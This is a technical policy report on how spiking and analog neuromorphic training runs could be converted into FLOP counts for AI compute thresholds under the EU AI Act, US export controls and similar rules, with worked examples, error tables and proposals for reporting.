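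The usual formula fails when the array solves equations instead of multiplying. With a suitable feedback circuit, an array can settle on the inputs that would produce a given set of outputs. Solving for 256 unknowns with standard elimination takes about 11 million FLOP, 85 times as many as multiplying by the same matrix. A different digital method would give a different total. *Analog and hybrid computing in the 21st century* cites a 2025 demonstration that used analog matrix computing for second-order training, which relies on information about how the gradient changes. A developer using such a method would have to name the digital algorithm behind its FLOP count.

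### A product that was never a number

The products inside an analog array are physical quantities that the chip never stores in any number format, so on a literal reading of the EU definition, none of them is a floating-point operation. The digital circuits around IBM's arrays still add some FLOP, because they convert each output to a 16-bit floating-point number and correct it. If correction and scaling take three multiply-adds per output, one read involves 1,536 FLOP.

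The table applies the three legal readings to one array and to an imaginary run with 10^20 such reads, leaving out weight updates.

| Reading | One read | 10^20 reads | Against the EU's 10^25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Literal | 1,536 | 1.5 × 10^23 | Below |
| Functional | about 131,000 | 1.3 × 10^25 | Above |
| Equivalent | about 131,000 | 1.3 × 10^25 | Above |

The functional and equivalent readings give almost the same count here because the array uses every connection, as a GPU would. For ordinary matrix multiplication, analog chips are therefore easier to convert than spiking chips, and the functional count is again the best main figure. When a GPU multiplies small matrices with a single instruction, developers count every multiplication and addition it performs. This weakens an argument a developer might make under New York's RAISE Act, that an entire read is a single "computational operation",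 which would reduce the total to 10^20.

US export controls offer some support for counting analog arithmetic, because entry 4A090 covers analog and hybrid computers as well as digital ones. A computer containing the IBM chip, which combines analog arrays with digital correction circuits, could reasonably count as hybrid. However, the entry's technical note doesn't define an analog operation.

If the analog part counts despite 3A090's reference to "digital processing units", the IBM chip's total processing performance is 63.1 × 8, or about 505, roughly a tenth of the 4,800 threshold. The factor of 8 is the bit length of the longer of the two numbers being multiplied, here the 8-bit input, so the precision of the weights has no effect. For a chip that combined 1-bit inputs with analog weights, the rating would depend on the weights' effective precision, and the Bureau of Industry and Security's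 notes give no method for measuring it.

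## A training run converted by every method

An earlier section used a model with 50 billion parameters and 10 trillion training tokens to show the computation that time steps require on GPUs. This section assumes that a spiking machine does all of that training instead, though nobody has reported such a run. Even on eight rented H100 GPUs, the spiking language model in *NeuronSpark* (2026) trained on only 2.1 billion tokens before the rental ended.

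The hypothetical run has four inputs:

- 5 × 10^10 synapses, each with its own weight
- 10^13 training tokens
- 4 time steps per token
- 0.15 spikes per neuron per time step

The assumed firing rate of 15% is realistic, if a little high. *Event-triggered Implicit Perturbation for Zeroth-Order Fine-Tuning of Spiking Transformers* (2026) reports average rates below 15% at every step in the attention layers of an image classifier, though some blocks reached about 20%. The calculation also assumes that every neuron has the same number of outgoing connections, so that 15% of synapses carry a spike at each step.

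### Six totals

1. **Same-size conventional model.** As before, the standard formula gives 3 × 10^24 FLOP.
2. **Every synapse at every step.** For a GPU simulation of the spiking network, the four time steps raise that to 1.2 × 10^25.
3. **Forward accumulates.** Synapses × tokens × steps comes to 2 × 10^24 chances for a spike to cross a synapse. Spikes take 15% of them, so the machine performs 3 × 10^23 accumulates at 1 FLOP each.
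4. **Forward accumulates and learning.** If the learning rule needs two further operations for each of those events, the total triples to 9 × 10^23.
5. **Energy-weighted forward count.** With the 45-nanometre constants, each accumulate is worth 0.39 FLOP, for a total of about 1.2 × 10^23.
6. **Brain estimate.** At 100 FLOP per forward event, the top of Carlsmith's range, the total is 3 × 10^25.

| Method | FLOP per forward event | Total | Against 10^23 | Against 10^25 | Against 10^26 |
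|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy-weighted forward count | 0.39 | 1.2 × 10^23 | Above | Below | Below |
| Forward accumulates | 1 | 3 × 10^23 | Above | Below | Below |
| Forward accumulates and learning | 3 | 9 × 10^23 | Above | Below | Below |
| Same-size conventional model | 10 | 3 × 10^24 | Above | Below | Below |
| Every synapse at every step | 40 | 1.2 × 10^25 | Above | Above | Below |
| Brain estimate, high end | 100 | 3 × 10^25 | Above | Above | Below |

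The highest total is about 250 times the lowest. The EU's 30% margin allows the true figure to be anywhere from 0.7 to 1.3 times the reported one, so the top of the allowed range is less than twice the bottom. About nine such ranges, placed end to end, would cover the spread from the first row to the last.

All six methods put the run below California's threshold and above the European Commission's indicative criterion of 10^23 for general-purpose models, though a 30% error could put the energy figure below that criterion. Whether the run exceeds the EU's 10^25 threshold depends on the method.

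The fortyfold gap between forward accumulates and the full GPU simulation has three sources. The simulation also computes the 85% of connections that are silent, which multiplies the count by 6.7. Its count includes multiplications as well as additions, which doubles the total, and a backward pass, which triples it. A fair count has to include the backward pass if the machine performs one. The other two factors, which together multiply the count by about 13, depend on the counting method.

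The third row, 9 × 10^23, is the best main figure because it is the arithmetic total for the whole of training. The GPU simulation figure is above 10^25, so the developer should also contact the AI Office before training ends.

### Varying the firing rate and the time steps

The next table varies the two inputs specific to spiking. The total for the same-size conventional model stays at 3 × 10^24 because it depends on neither input. The energy figure is always 0.39 times the number of forward accumulates.

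| Spikes per neuron per step | Time steps | Forward accumulates | Forward and learning | Every synapse at every step | 100 FLOP per event |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 4 | 3 × 10^23 | 9 × 10^23 | 1.2 × 10^25 | 3 × 10^25 |
| 0.062 | 4 | 1.2 × 10^23 | 3.7 × 10^23 | 1.2 × 10^25 | 1.2 × 10^25 |
| 0.15 | 2 | 1.5 × 10^23 | 4.5 × 10^23 | 6 × 10^24 | 1.5 × 10^25 |
| 0.075 | 8 | 3 × 10^23 | 9 × 10^23 | 2.4 × 10^25 | 3 × 10^25 |
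| 0.357 | 7 | 1.2 × 10^24 | 3.7 × 10^24 | 2.1 × 10^25 | 1.2 × 10^26 |

The second row uses the rate that *Matterhorn* (2026) reports for a spiking version of the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA. The last row uses Pan and colleagues' coding in SpikingBrain2.0, which spreads each activation over seven steps and leaves 64% of the slots empty.

The GPU simulation's FLOP count depends only on the number of steps. At three steps it would be 9 × 10^24, just under the EU threshold, however often the neurons fired. The event-based totals depend on the number of spikes per token, which is the firing rate multiplied by the number of steps, so halving the rate and doubling the steps leaves them unchanged.

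With four time steps, the main figure cannot reach 10^25 at any firing rate, because the forward and learning operations would total only 6 × 10^24 even if every neuron fired at every step. The energy figure is only slightly above 10^23 and would fall below it if the firing rate were 12% instead of 15%.

Some codes limit the number of spikes directly. In *Large Language Models with At Most One Spike per Neuron*, Zhao, Omidi and colleagues (2026) built spiking language models of up to 1.5 billion parameters in which each neuron fires at most once in a window of several steps. If the hypothetical run used such a code, with one window per token, its forward count could not exceed 5 × 10^23 however many steps the window had, though the compute needed to simulate it on GPUs would still grow with each step.

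### What learning costs

The assumption of two operations per event fits a local rule that performs one multiplication and one addition whenever a spike arrives, but other rules require many more or fewer operations.

The backward pass of standard surrogate-gradient training takes 4 FLOP for each of the 2 × 10^24 combinations of synapse, token and step, whether or not a neuron fires. *Event-Driven Learning for Spiking Neural Networks* (2024) describes methods that send spike gradients back only when a neuron fires, and reports that they gave almost the same learning results as the standard method.

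The backward pass can also be limited to neurons whose potential is close to the firing threshold, whether or not they fire. *Sparse Spiking Gradient Descent* (Perez-Nieves and Goodman, 2021) calculates gradients only for these neurons. On three data sets of images and spoken digits, they made up no more than 2% of neurons on average, and accuracy was practically the same as with the full calculation. The networks had only a few hundred neurons, so the share could be quite different in a large language model.

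| Where the backward pass computes gradients | Learning operations | Forward and learning |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons near the threshold (2%) | 1.6 × 10^23 | 4.6 × 10^23 |
| No backward pass: two operations per event | 6 × 10^23 | 9 × 10^23 |
| Neurons that fire (15%) | 1.2 × 10^24 | 1.5 × 10^24 |
| All neurons at all steps | 8 × 10^24 | 8.3 × 10^24 |

These totals all use the same conversion factor, yet the largest is 18 times the smallest. The last row, 8.3 × 10^24, also applies to in-the-loop training with a dense backward pass, and it is close enough to 10^25 for the 30% margin to matter. The learning rule therefore probably deserves more of a developer's attention than the value of an accumulate.

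### What the developer should attach

The European Commission expects providers to document their assumptions, their method of estimation and the uncertainty in the result. For this run, the documentation could look like this:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Event log | 3.0 × 10^23 forward events, from chip counters, broken down by layer and by stage of training |
| Time step | 4 steps per token for all tokens, with the duration of each step |
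| Fan-out | 1,000 outgoing connections per neuron; 50 million neurons |
| Conversion factor | 1 FLOP per accumulate, because each event adds one weight |
| Learning rule | Local rule, two operations per event: 6.0 × 10^23 |
| Neuron updates | Four operations per neuron per step: 8 × 10^21 |
| Reported total | 9.1 × 10^23 |
| Dense upper bound | 1.2 × 10^25, for every synapse at every step, forward and backward |
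| Uncertainty | Gaps in the log, and any layers or periods the developer had to estimate |

The neuron updates add less than 1%, but that is enough to change the second significant figure.

**Event log.** The log must record running totals because there are too many spikes to store individually. With 1,000 connections per neuron, the run would produce 3 × 10^20 spikes. Recording a 32-bit identifier for each would take 1.2 × 10^21 bytes, enough to fill more than a billion one-terabyte drives.

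SpiNNaker machines already keep suitable totals. According to sPyNNaker's *synapse_provenance Struct Reference*, the software records the number of presynaptic events in a 32-bit counter, which can hold only about 4.3 billion. Scholze, Partzsch and colleagues (2026), in *The SpiNNaker2 chip*, report up to 12 million synaptic events per second on a single core, enough to fill a 32-bit counter in six minutes. A developer would have to read and reset the counter more often than that, or the total would be too low.

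SpiNNaker 2 also has 16 configurable counters in the circuit that routes messages between cores. They count packets, and one packet can deliver a spike to many neurons, so the counts are useful only together with the fan-out.

**Fan-out.** The average firing rate could understate the operation count in this run too, if neurons with more connections fire more often. Suppose a tenth of the neurons hold half of all connections and fire at 50% of steps, while the rest fire at 11%. The average neuron fires at 15% of steps, but the average connection carries a spike at 31% of steps, which doubles the forward count to 6.1 × 10^23.

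Some networks vary the number of time steps. *NeuronSpark*, for example, specifies only a maximum. In such cases, the developer should report both the maximum and the average over all training tokens.

A conversion factor should be reported with its derivation. *Fractional-order Spiking Neural Network* (2025) defines κ as the energy of a MAC divided by the energy of an accumulate, which is 5.1 with the usual constants. It then states that MAC energy equals (κ + 1) times accumulate energy, which would make κ 4.1. In the hypothetical run, dividing by 4.1 instead of 5.1 would raise the energy figure from 1.2 × 10^23 to about 1.5 × 10^23. A reviewer who had only the final number could not tell where the difference came from.

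### Recomputing the total from the architecture

A reviewer can begin by dividing the number of forward events by the number of synapses times the number of tokens, which here gives 0.6 spikes per connection per token. Dividing that by the four steps per token gives 0.15, which should match the firing rate in the log.

This division catches a common confusion, because papers define the firing rate in two ways. *Multiplication-Free Parallelizable Spiking Neurons with Efficient Spatio-Temporal Dynamics* (2025) multiplies the rate by the number of time steps, so its rate is per step. *ReSpike* (2024) defines the rate as each neuron's total spikes over all steps, so its formula has no separate term for time steps. In the hypothetical run, the first rate is 0.15 and the second is 0.6. Putting 0.15 into the *ReSpike* formula would give 7.5 × 10^22 forward accumulates, a quarter of the true number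 and below the Commission's 10^23. Like other papers, *ReSpike* also uses "FLOPs" to mean MACs, so converting them at two FLOPs per MAC before applying the formula would double the count.

Published figures can be hard to reproduce even when the main inputs are known. *Spike-driven Large Language Model* (2026) lists 1.92 billion FLOPs for one layer of a spiking Llama 2 7B, using 1,024 tokens, a rate of 0.223 and eight steps. The layer has 4,096 × 4,096 weights, so tokens × weights × rate gives 3.8 billion. If the rate is per step, the eight steps raise this to 31 billion, 16 times the listed figure. The listed figure would be right if the rate covered all eight steps and half of the weights were zero. In a legal filing, the developer should have to confirm both conditions.

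A reviewer could also rerun a small sample of the training data. The event counts should be close but need not be identical. Scholze and colleagues note that SpiNNaker 2's cores can drift out of step when their workload is too high, so the chip doesn't guarantee exact reproducibility.

### Comparing it with run time and energy

Hala Point has room for the model's 50 billion synapses, but at full speed it would need 25 years to process the forward events alone. Finishing in 100 days would take about 91 such machines, each training a copy of the model on part of the data. If the filing listed 20 machines and 100 days, the claimed events would be more than four times what the hardware could process.

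Run time can show that a reported total is impossibly high, but it is less able to show that one is too low, which matters more to a regulator. Suppose a developer with 91 machines left out the time steps and reported a quarter of the events. The machines would appear to have run at about 25% of their maximum speed, which is believable because Intel's own test of Hala Point used about 26%. To detect under-reporting like this, the reviewer needs measured utilisation.

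The duration of a time step also limits training speed. SpiNNaker 2 typically advances in steps of one millisecond, so one copy of the model would need about 1,300 years to complete 4 × 10^13 steps, even with unlimited cores. A 100-day run would need more than 4,600 copies working in parallel, so the filing should include the number of copies.

The reviewer must also use the peak speed that matches the type of workload. Scholze and colleagues report that a SpiNNaker 2 chip handles about 1.8 billion synaptic events per second in a spiking network, but up to 4.5 trillion operations per second when it multiplies ordinary 8-bit matrices. Using the matrix figure as H for a spiking run would make the total about 2,500 times too high.

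An energy figure is useful only if someone measured it. According to Intel, Hala Point draws at most 2,600 watts, or 6.8 pJ per synaptic operation at full speed. At that rate, the forward events would use up to 570 megawatt-hours. They would appear to use only 75 megawatt-hours at the 45-nanometre figure of 0.9 pJ per event.

A figure of 75 megawatt-hours in a filing was almost certainly calculated from the event count. *Neuromorphic Decoding and Dynamical Image Reconstruction* (2026) uses this method openly, counting synaptic operations over a forward pass and leaving out the energy used to move data. Zhao and colleagues likewise describe their energy figure as a proxy based on spike counts. Such estimates are reasonable in research, but they can't be used to check the event count because they are calculated from it.

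### What the common errors look like

The table shows how each mistake would change the main figure of 9 × 10^23, leaving neuron updates aside.

| Error | Reported total | Sign in the numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Events for one time step multiplied by the number of tokens | 2.25 × 10^23 | Forward events ÷ (synapses × tokens) equals the firing rate per step |
| Spikes per token mistaken for a rate per step | 3.6 × 10^24 | The implied rate is 0.6 per step; in a busier network it could exceed 1, which is impossible |
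| Learning or backward pass missing | 3 × 10^23 | The total equals the number of forward events |
| Each event counted as a MAC, in learning as well | 1.8 × 10^24 | Six operations per event instead of three |
| Finished model's firing rate used for the whole run | 3.6 × 10^23 | Logs from early in training show more spikes than the filing assumes |

The fifth error is likely when training discourages spikes. *Neuromorphic Decoding and Dynamical Image Reconstruction* adds a penalty for frequent firing, which makes the network sparser. The table uses an assumed firing rate that falls steadily from 0.24 to 0.06 during training. The average is still 0.15, but the finished model fires at 0.06, so using the finished model's rate gives 40% of the true total.

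A per-execution figure is easy to recognise if the developer never multiplied it by anything. One time step of this model involves 7.5 × 10^9 events, and one token involves 3 × 10^10. Either number would be far too small as a training total for a model with 50 billion synapses, because the average synapse would have carried less than one spike in the whole of training.

A count can correctly omit the backward pass, because some training methods don't use one. Zeroth-order methods change the weights slightly, run the network forward again and use the difference in the result to decide how to adjust the weights. If a method used two forward passes per token, the run would take 6 × 10^23 accumulates plus the operations needed to change the weights. The reviewer should therefore check which learning rule the run used before correcting the count.

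The total may also leave out neuron updates, since *Fractional-order Spiking Neural Network* notes that no method for calculating the neurons' own energy is widely used. A total that is an exact multiple of the event count suggests this omission. The missing updates amount to 2.7% of the forward events if each neuron has 1,000 connections, and 24% if it has 111, Hala Point's average at full capacity.

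The type of neuron affects that share. Lemaire and colleagues add only one MAC per neuron per step for the leak, which is two operations rather than the four assumed here. The neuron in *Multiplication-Free Parallelizable Spiking Neurons* can draw on all earlier steps, and its maximum energy over T steps is 0.515T² + 1.415T pJ. Going from four steps to eight raises that maximum from 14 pJ to 44 pJ, so a reviewer can't scale up an update count from a shorter run in proportion to the number of steps.

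## Where a conversion becomes arbitrary

A sound conversion to FLOP should give the same total for two training runs that compute the same thing. If a developer rewrites a spiking network so that the same inputs still produce the same outputs, but the converted total changes, then part of that total depends on how the developer wrote the network. No method of counting operations passes this test completely. Some methods fail only when the rewrite changes how much work the machine does, while others fail even when the work is unchanged.

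### Same result, different count

**Halving the time step.** The leaky neuron in the first section keeps 90% of its potential from one step to the next. A developer could halve the step and raise that share to the square root of 0.9, about 0.949. A potential of 0.95 would then fall to 0.90 after one short step and to 0.86 after two, the same value it would reach after one long step. If the developer also adjusts the reset, the same spikes occur at the same times, and the added steps contain none.

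As with the previous section's hypothetical run, the number of synaptic operations stays the same, but neuron updates double, and the total from counting every synapse at every step doubles from 1.2 × 10^25 to 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP.

**Changing the code.** An 8-bit value can be any whole number from 0 to 255. In a rate code, a neuron sends the value 200 as 200 spikes. In a timing code, it sends one spike, and its arrival time conveys the value.

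Both codes can produce exactly the same weighted sum. Suppose a neuron without a leak receives 1,000 inputs, with an average value of 127.5, over 255 time steps.

- With the rate code, every spike adds its weight to the potential, which takes 127,500 accumulates.
- With the timing code, the spike for a value of 200 arrives when 200 steps remain. The neuron adds the weight to a second running sum, and at every step it adds that sum to its potential. The weight therefore enters the potential 200 times. The whole calculation takes at most 1,000 accumulates and 255 further additions.

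A conventional neuron would need 1,000 MACs, or 2,000 FLOP. If each addition counts as one FLOP, the rate code needs about 64 times as many FLOP as the conventional neuron, and the timing code needs about a third fewer than the conventional neuron.

**Moving work into the neuron.** The 255 further additions in the timing code are neuron updates, so a count of synaptic operations alone would miss a fifth of the arithmetic, and in other cases it can miss much more. If each spike's effect fades over time, a chip can store a fading current for each of 1,000 connections or add the weights into one fading current. The results are identical if all the currents fade at the same rate, but the first design needs 1,000 multiplications per step and the second needs one. A fixed factor that includes the fading, such as Sarpeshkar's 40 FLOP per spike, would give both designs the same FLOP count.

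Some chips build the neuron around a capacitor that leaks charge continuously, so there are no update steps to count. Suppose the capacitor's potential falls to 36.8% of its starting value in 20 milliseconds. A simple simulation with one-millisecond steps takes 20 updates and gives 35.8%, while one with steps a tenth as long takes 200 updates and gives 36.7%. An exact formula needs one evaluation. The capacitor's FLOP equivalent therefore depends on the solver and on how much error the reviewer accepts.

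| Change | Synaptic operations | State updates | Every synapse at every step | Same-size conventional model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halve the time step | Same | Double | Doubles | Same |
| Replace the rate code with the timing code | 127,500 → 1,000 | 0 → 255 | Same | Same |
| Merge 1,000 fading currents | Same | 1,000 → 1 per step | Same | Same |
| Replace a digital neuron with a capacitor | Same | No defined number | No defined number | Same |

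Only the last column passes every time, because the standard formula uses the number of parameters and training tokens and ignores the chip. The abandoned export control 4E091 would also have passed, because it disregarded implementation. But both depend on which conventional calculation is chosen.

### What complexity theory adds

Complexity theory studies how the resources needed to solve a problem grow with its size, usually on a conventional computer. *On the computational power and complexity of Spiking Neural Networks* (Kwisthout and Donselaar, 2020) extends it to spiking networks, measuring time in steps, space by the size of the network and energy by the total number of spikes. A neuron can fire at most once per step, so the number of spikes can't exceed the number of neurons multiplied by the number of steps.

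The model also includes a conventional computer that builds the network, and it limits that computer's time and memory. Without those limits, the computer could calculate the answer and build a network that only outputs it, which would make the network look extremely efficient. A training total similarly misses computation if it leaves out a conventional processor that prepares the data or calculates the weight changes.

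One example is searching a list of n numbers for a given value. A network with the list and the target built in needs at most n + 2 spikes. A more general network, which receives both as input, may need 2n + 2. For 1,000 numbers, the limit is 1,002 spikes for the first network and 2,002 for the second, although both perform the same search.

Kwisthout and Donselaar then prove that if a spiking network and the conventional computer that builds it both work in polynomial time (time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length), together they can solve only problems that a conventional computer could also solve in polynomial time. This is because a conventional computer can simulate the network by going through its neurons at every step. The result offers some reassurance to a regulator who fears that neuromorphic machines have a kind of power that conventional ones lack.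 But it doesn't help set the conversion factor, because polynomial time ignores constant multipliers, so the proof would hold whether a synaptic operation were worth 1 FLOP or a million.

Aimone (2025), in *Neuromorphic Computing*, shows that time and space on neuromorphic hardware scale as they would on a conventional system with unlimited processors. This result also concerns growth rates, so the ratio between the two machines' operation counts could still differ from one problem to the next.

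Finding the shortest route on a map shows how much the conversion to FLOPs can differ. In a spiking network, each junction can be represented by a neuron and each road by a connection whose delay equals the road's length. The starting neuron fires, and every other neuron fires once, when the first spike reaches it. The destination neuron's firing time equals the length of the shortest route.

With 4,000 one-way roads, the network needs at most 4,000 synaptic operations. If the spikes take 50 steps to arrive, a simulation that checks every connection at every step needs 200,000 checks. Measuring the roads in units a tenth as long raises the number of checks to 2 million but doesn't change the number of spikes. A good conventional route-finding program also needs about one addition per road, plus some work to keep the junctions in order. One synaptic operation is therefore worth roughly 1,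 50 or 500 conventional ones, depending on the conventional method and the map's units.

So theory does not support a single factor for all neuromorphic computation. The field is also young. *Computational Complexity of Neuromorphic Algorithms* calls the lack of theoretical foundations one of the field's biggest challenges and, like Kwisthout and Donselaar, claims only to take first steps. The ratio varies less for language model training, a much narrower task that is mostly matrix multiplication. But even in Yan and colleagues' four networks, the dense-equivalent value of an accumulate ranged from 0.44 to 12 FLOP.

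### GPU totals are conventional too

A developer could fairly reply to these objections that GPU totals also fail the test. Suppose a program multiplies a vector of 100 numbers by two 100 × 100 matrices. Applying the matrices one after the other takes 40,000 FLOP. Multiplying the matrices together first and then applying the result gives the same output but takes about 2 million FLOP, roughly fifty times as many.

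The official rules add their own conventions. A MAC counts as two operations by custom, and counting it as one would halve every total. The European Commission ignores numerical precision. It also excludes recomputed activations, so a provider that repeats the whole forward pass performs eight operations per parameter per token but reports six.

The reply is right that counting an accumulate as one FLOP is no more arbitrary than counting a MAC as two, but it works less well as a defence of dense-equivalent factors. Counting a MAC as one operation would halve all GPU totals, so legislators could have set the threshold at 5 × 10^24 and caught the same models. With spiking networks, changing the convention can change which of two runs is larger, and no adjustment to the threshold can correct for that. In the previous section, the version with eight time steps and a firing rate of 0.075 had a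 quarter as many forward accumulates as the version with seven steps and a rate of 0.357, but its total was higher when every synapse was counted at every step, at 2.4 × 10^25 against 2.1 × 10^25.

A rate code with 127,500 accumulates takes extra time and electricity to run, just as multiplying matrices in a wasteful order does on a GPU. The arithmetic count rises because the machine does more work. Halving the time step, by contrast, adds 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP to the simulation total without adding any spikes. The conversion becomes arbitrary at about this point, where it starts to count operations that no machine performed.

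### A factor of ten and fifteen months of progress

An arbitrary conversion factor might not matter much if the threshold itself is a rough guide to capability. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimates that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year. At that rate, a factor of ten equals about 15 months of progress, and the 250-fold spread between methods in the hypothetical run equals about three years.

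According to IT之家, Anthropic's McCandlish said that outsiders generally overestimate the compute behind Claude, and that some models that advanced the frontier were trained with less than 10^26 FLOP. He warned that a threshold of 10^26 alone could miss capable models, and said that relying on it had already left an incident involving Hugging Face outside the rules. Anthropic has proposed a threshold of 10^25, a tenfold reduction. McCandlish expects this to affect Anthropic more than most developers, because the company believes it trains more efficiently.

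A tenfold error in converting synaptic operations would be no worse than the uncertainty regulators already accept about what a given amount of compute can produce. That is a good reason not to spend years perfecting the conversion factor, but it doesn't justify leaving the factor open. Regulators can lower the threshold as better algorithms gradually spread, but without an agreed factor, two developers could complete identical runs on the same day and report totals ten times apart, so that only one had to notify the regulator.

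### How export officials compared unlike computers

US export officials spent decades trying to rate different kinds of computer on one scale. One of their measures in the 1980s was the Processing Data Rate. Lawrence's *Issues in Interpreting the Export Administration Regulations' "Processing Data Rate"* explained that new and varied architectures made the measure's definitions hard to apply consistently. It was difficult, for example, to decide which instructions to choose and how many bits an operand had.

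From 1991 exporters used Composite Theoretical Performance (CTP), measured in millions of theoretical operations per second (Mtops). The Export Administration Regulations' *Commerce Control List* (2001) gives the method:

1. Find the rate, R. For a floating-point unit, this is its additions or multiplications per second, whichever is higher. For an integer unit that can add, it is a third of its additions per second.
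2. Multiply R by a word-length adjustment, L = 1/3 + bits ÷ 96. This is 1 for 64-bit numbers, 0.5 for 16-bit and 0.42 for 8-bit.
3. Add up the units. The fastest counts in full. The others count at 75% if they share memory, and at 75% down to 30% if they don't, with a further reduction for slow connections.

An 8-bit integer addition therefore counted as 1/3 × 0.42, or about 0.14, of a 64-bit floating-point operation, and as 0.28 of a 16-bit one. So for 15 years the US government had an official conversion factor for the addition that a spiking chip performs. Under the notes, exporters also had to disregard unusually short times for multiplying by 0 or 1, so these easy cases could not improve a chip's rating.

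By this formula, a Loihi 2 chip adding 0.33 trillion 8-bit weights per second would score about 46,000 Mtops before the reduction for combining its cores. Even if every core counted at 30%, the chip would score about 14,000, more than twice the 2001 control limit of 6,500. Under today's rules, the licensing threshold is about 900 times the chip's rating.

Regulators had to keep raising the limits. The Bureau of Export Administration's *Computers* (1994) raised the definition of a supercomputer from 195 Mtops. By December 2003, the general control level had risen from 28,000 to 190,000 Mtops, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *High Performance Computer Update* (2003). The industry's supporters argued that Mtops no longer reflected current technology, but the Congressional Research Service (2003) found no consensus on a replacement.

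Adjusted Peak Performance (APP) replaced Composite Theoretical Performance (CTP) in US export controls in April 2006. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *A Practitioner's Guide to Adjusted Peak Performance* (2006) explains that CTP had begun to rank computers wrongly. It overstated the performance of systems built from ordinary processors compared with vector supercomputers, which apply one instruction to a whole list of numbers. Calculating CTP sometimes required confidential design details, and even with those, experts had trouble agreeing on the answer. Officials had considered counting processors or adding memory bandwidth to the formula, but according to the Federal Register notice, all the alternatives raised problems of definition or needed still more confidential data.

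The new formula, Adjusted Peak Performance (APP), dropped the conversion between number formats:

APP = sum over all processors of W × R

R is now the processor's rate of floating-point additions and multiplications at 64 bits or more, in trillions per second. W is 0.9 for a vector processor and 0.3 for any other. Officials chose 0.3 to roughly approximate relative performance across a range of applications, so the weight was a convention supported by some evidence.

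APP was simple, but it failed the invariance test badly. The guide rates an ordinary AMD processor at 0.0052 trillion operations per second. A Cray XT3 with 4,096 of them has an APP of 0.3 × 0.0052 × 4,096, or 6.4, well above the control level of 0.75. Linking the same number of processors by Ethernet in groups of four would give an APP of 0.006, because only one group would count. The thousandfold gap served the rule's purpose of controlling specialised machines and leaving widely available clusters alone.

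APP gives a rating of zero to any processor that can't handle 64-bit floating-point numbers. Ignoring shorter operations suited the scientific work officials cared about in 2006, but a compute threshold can't do the same because those operations make up most of a spiking chip's computation. A literal reading of the EU definition has the same problem, since it also counts a spiking run as zero.

Engineers who built neural hardware in the 1990s used units that fit this problem more closely. Connections per second measured how fast a chip applied its weights when running a network, and connection updates per second measured how fast it changed them during learning. Some engineers multiplied the first figure by the bit lengths of the input and the weight, so a billion connections per second with 8-bit inputs and weights became 64 billion. This weighting has the same drawbacks as bit operations.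 The separate rate for learning would be worth reviving, because a reviewer estimating training compute from a chip's peak speed needs both rates.

### What a rule could fix by decree

According to the 2006 guide, an export rating must be easy to complete, independent of software, open to government audit and expressed as a single number. A count of synaptic operations can't be independent of software, because it depends on the network and its data. The other three requirements are a fair standard for a counting rule.

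| Rule | Total for the hypothetical run | What the regulator checks | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense-equivalent, one pass per token | 3 × 10^24 | Parameters and tokens | Ignores what the chip did |
| Dense-equivalent, every time step | 1.2 × 10^25 | Parameters, tokens and steps | Depends on a step length the developer chooses |
| Published table of factors | 9.1 × 10^23 | Event log | Needs updating for new hardware |
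| Upper bound from the hardware | Depends on the machines | Number of machines and running time | Counts idle capacity |
| Case-by-case designation | None | Evidence about the model | Slow and hard to predict |

Dense-equivalent counting is the easiest method to audit if the rule uses one pass per token, but it would treat spiking chips less favourably than mixture-of-experts models.

A published table would make the arithmetic factors official, including those for analog MACs and neuron updates, and would count weight changes by the arithmetic in the learning rule. It would settle most disputes between honest developers. Such a table can become outdated, as CTP did. When officials replaced CTP, they converted some of the old limits by finding a chip exactly at the limit and calculating its APP. For the limit of 6 Mtops, that chip was Intel's 386. A regulator revising a table of factors could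 use reference chips in the same way.

An upper bound would spare small developers the work of logging. If each synaptic event counts as two operations and each neuron update as four, Hala Point can perform about 1.7 × 10^15 operations per second. A developer would need about 670 such machines running at full capacity for 100 days to reach 10^25 operations. Anyone with far fewer could simply report the bound, plus an allowance for the processors that carry out learning.

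Kwisthout and Donselaar describe how to build a spike limit into the network itself. Every neuron sends its spikes to one extra neuron, which blocks the network from accepting an input once the total reaches a set number. If each of those connections had a weight equal to the sender's number of outgoing connections, the extra neuron would count synaptic operations instead of spikes. On a real machine, the chip's own counters are more practical.

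Case-by-case designation has a precedent in export law too, where the control on "neural computers" already had no performance figure in 2001. The European Commission can designate models, but it would first have to learn that a model exists and then find evidence of what it can do.

Loss could be part of that evidence. Kaplan describes a proposal by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, for each lab to set limits based on loss and other measurements, and to cross them only after reaching agreed milestones in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. Loss passes the invariance test, but pretraining loss doesn't reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to write code and solve science problems. Kashif and colleagues propose using energy per output instead of FLOP, but it fails the test because it varies with the chip's efficiency.

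The table of factors is the best basis for the reported total. Developers who are clearly below the threshold could use the hardware bound instead, and regulators could designate capable models that a count misses. In the EU, the Commission could add the table and the bound to the annex of its guidelines. Neither addition would change the Act's definition of a floating-point operation, so a provider could still argue in court for a count of zero.
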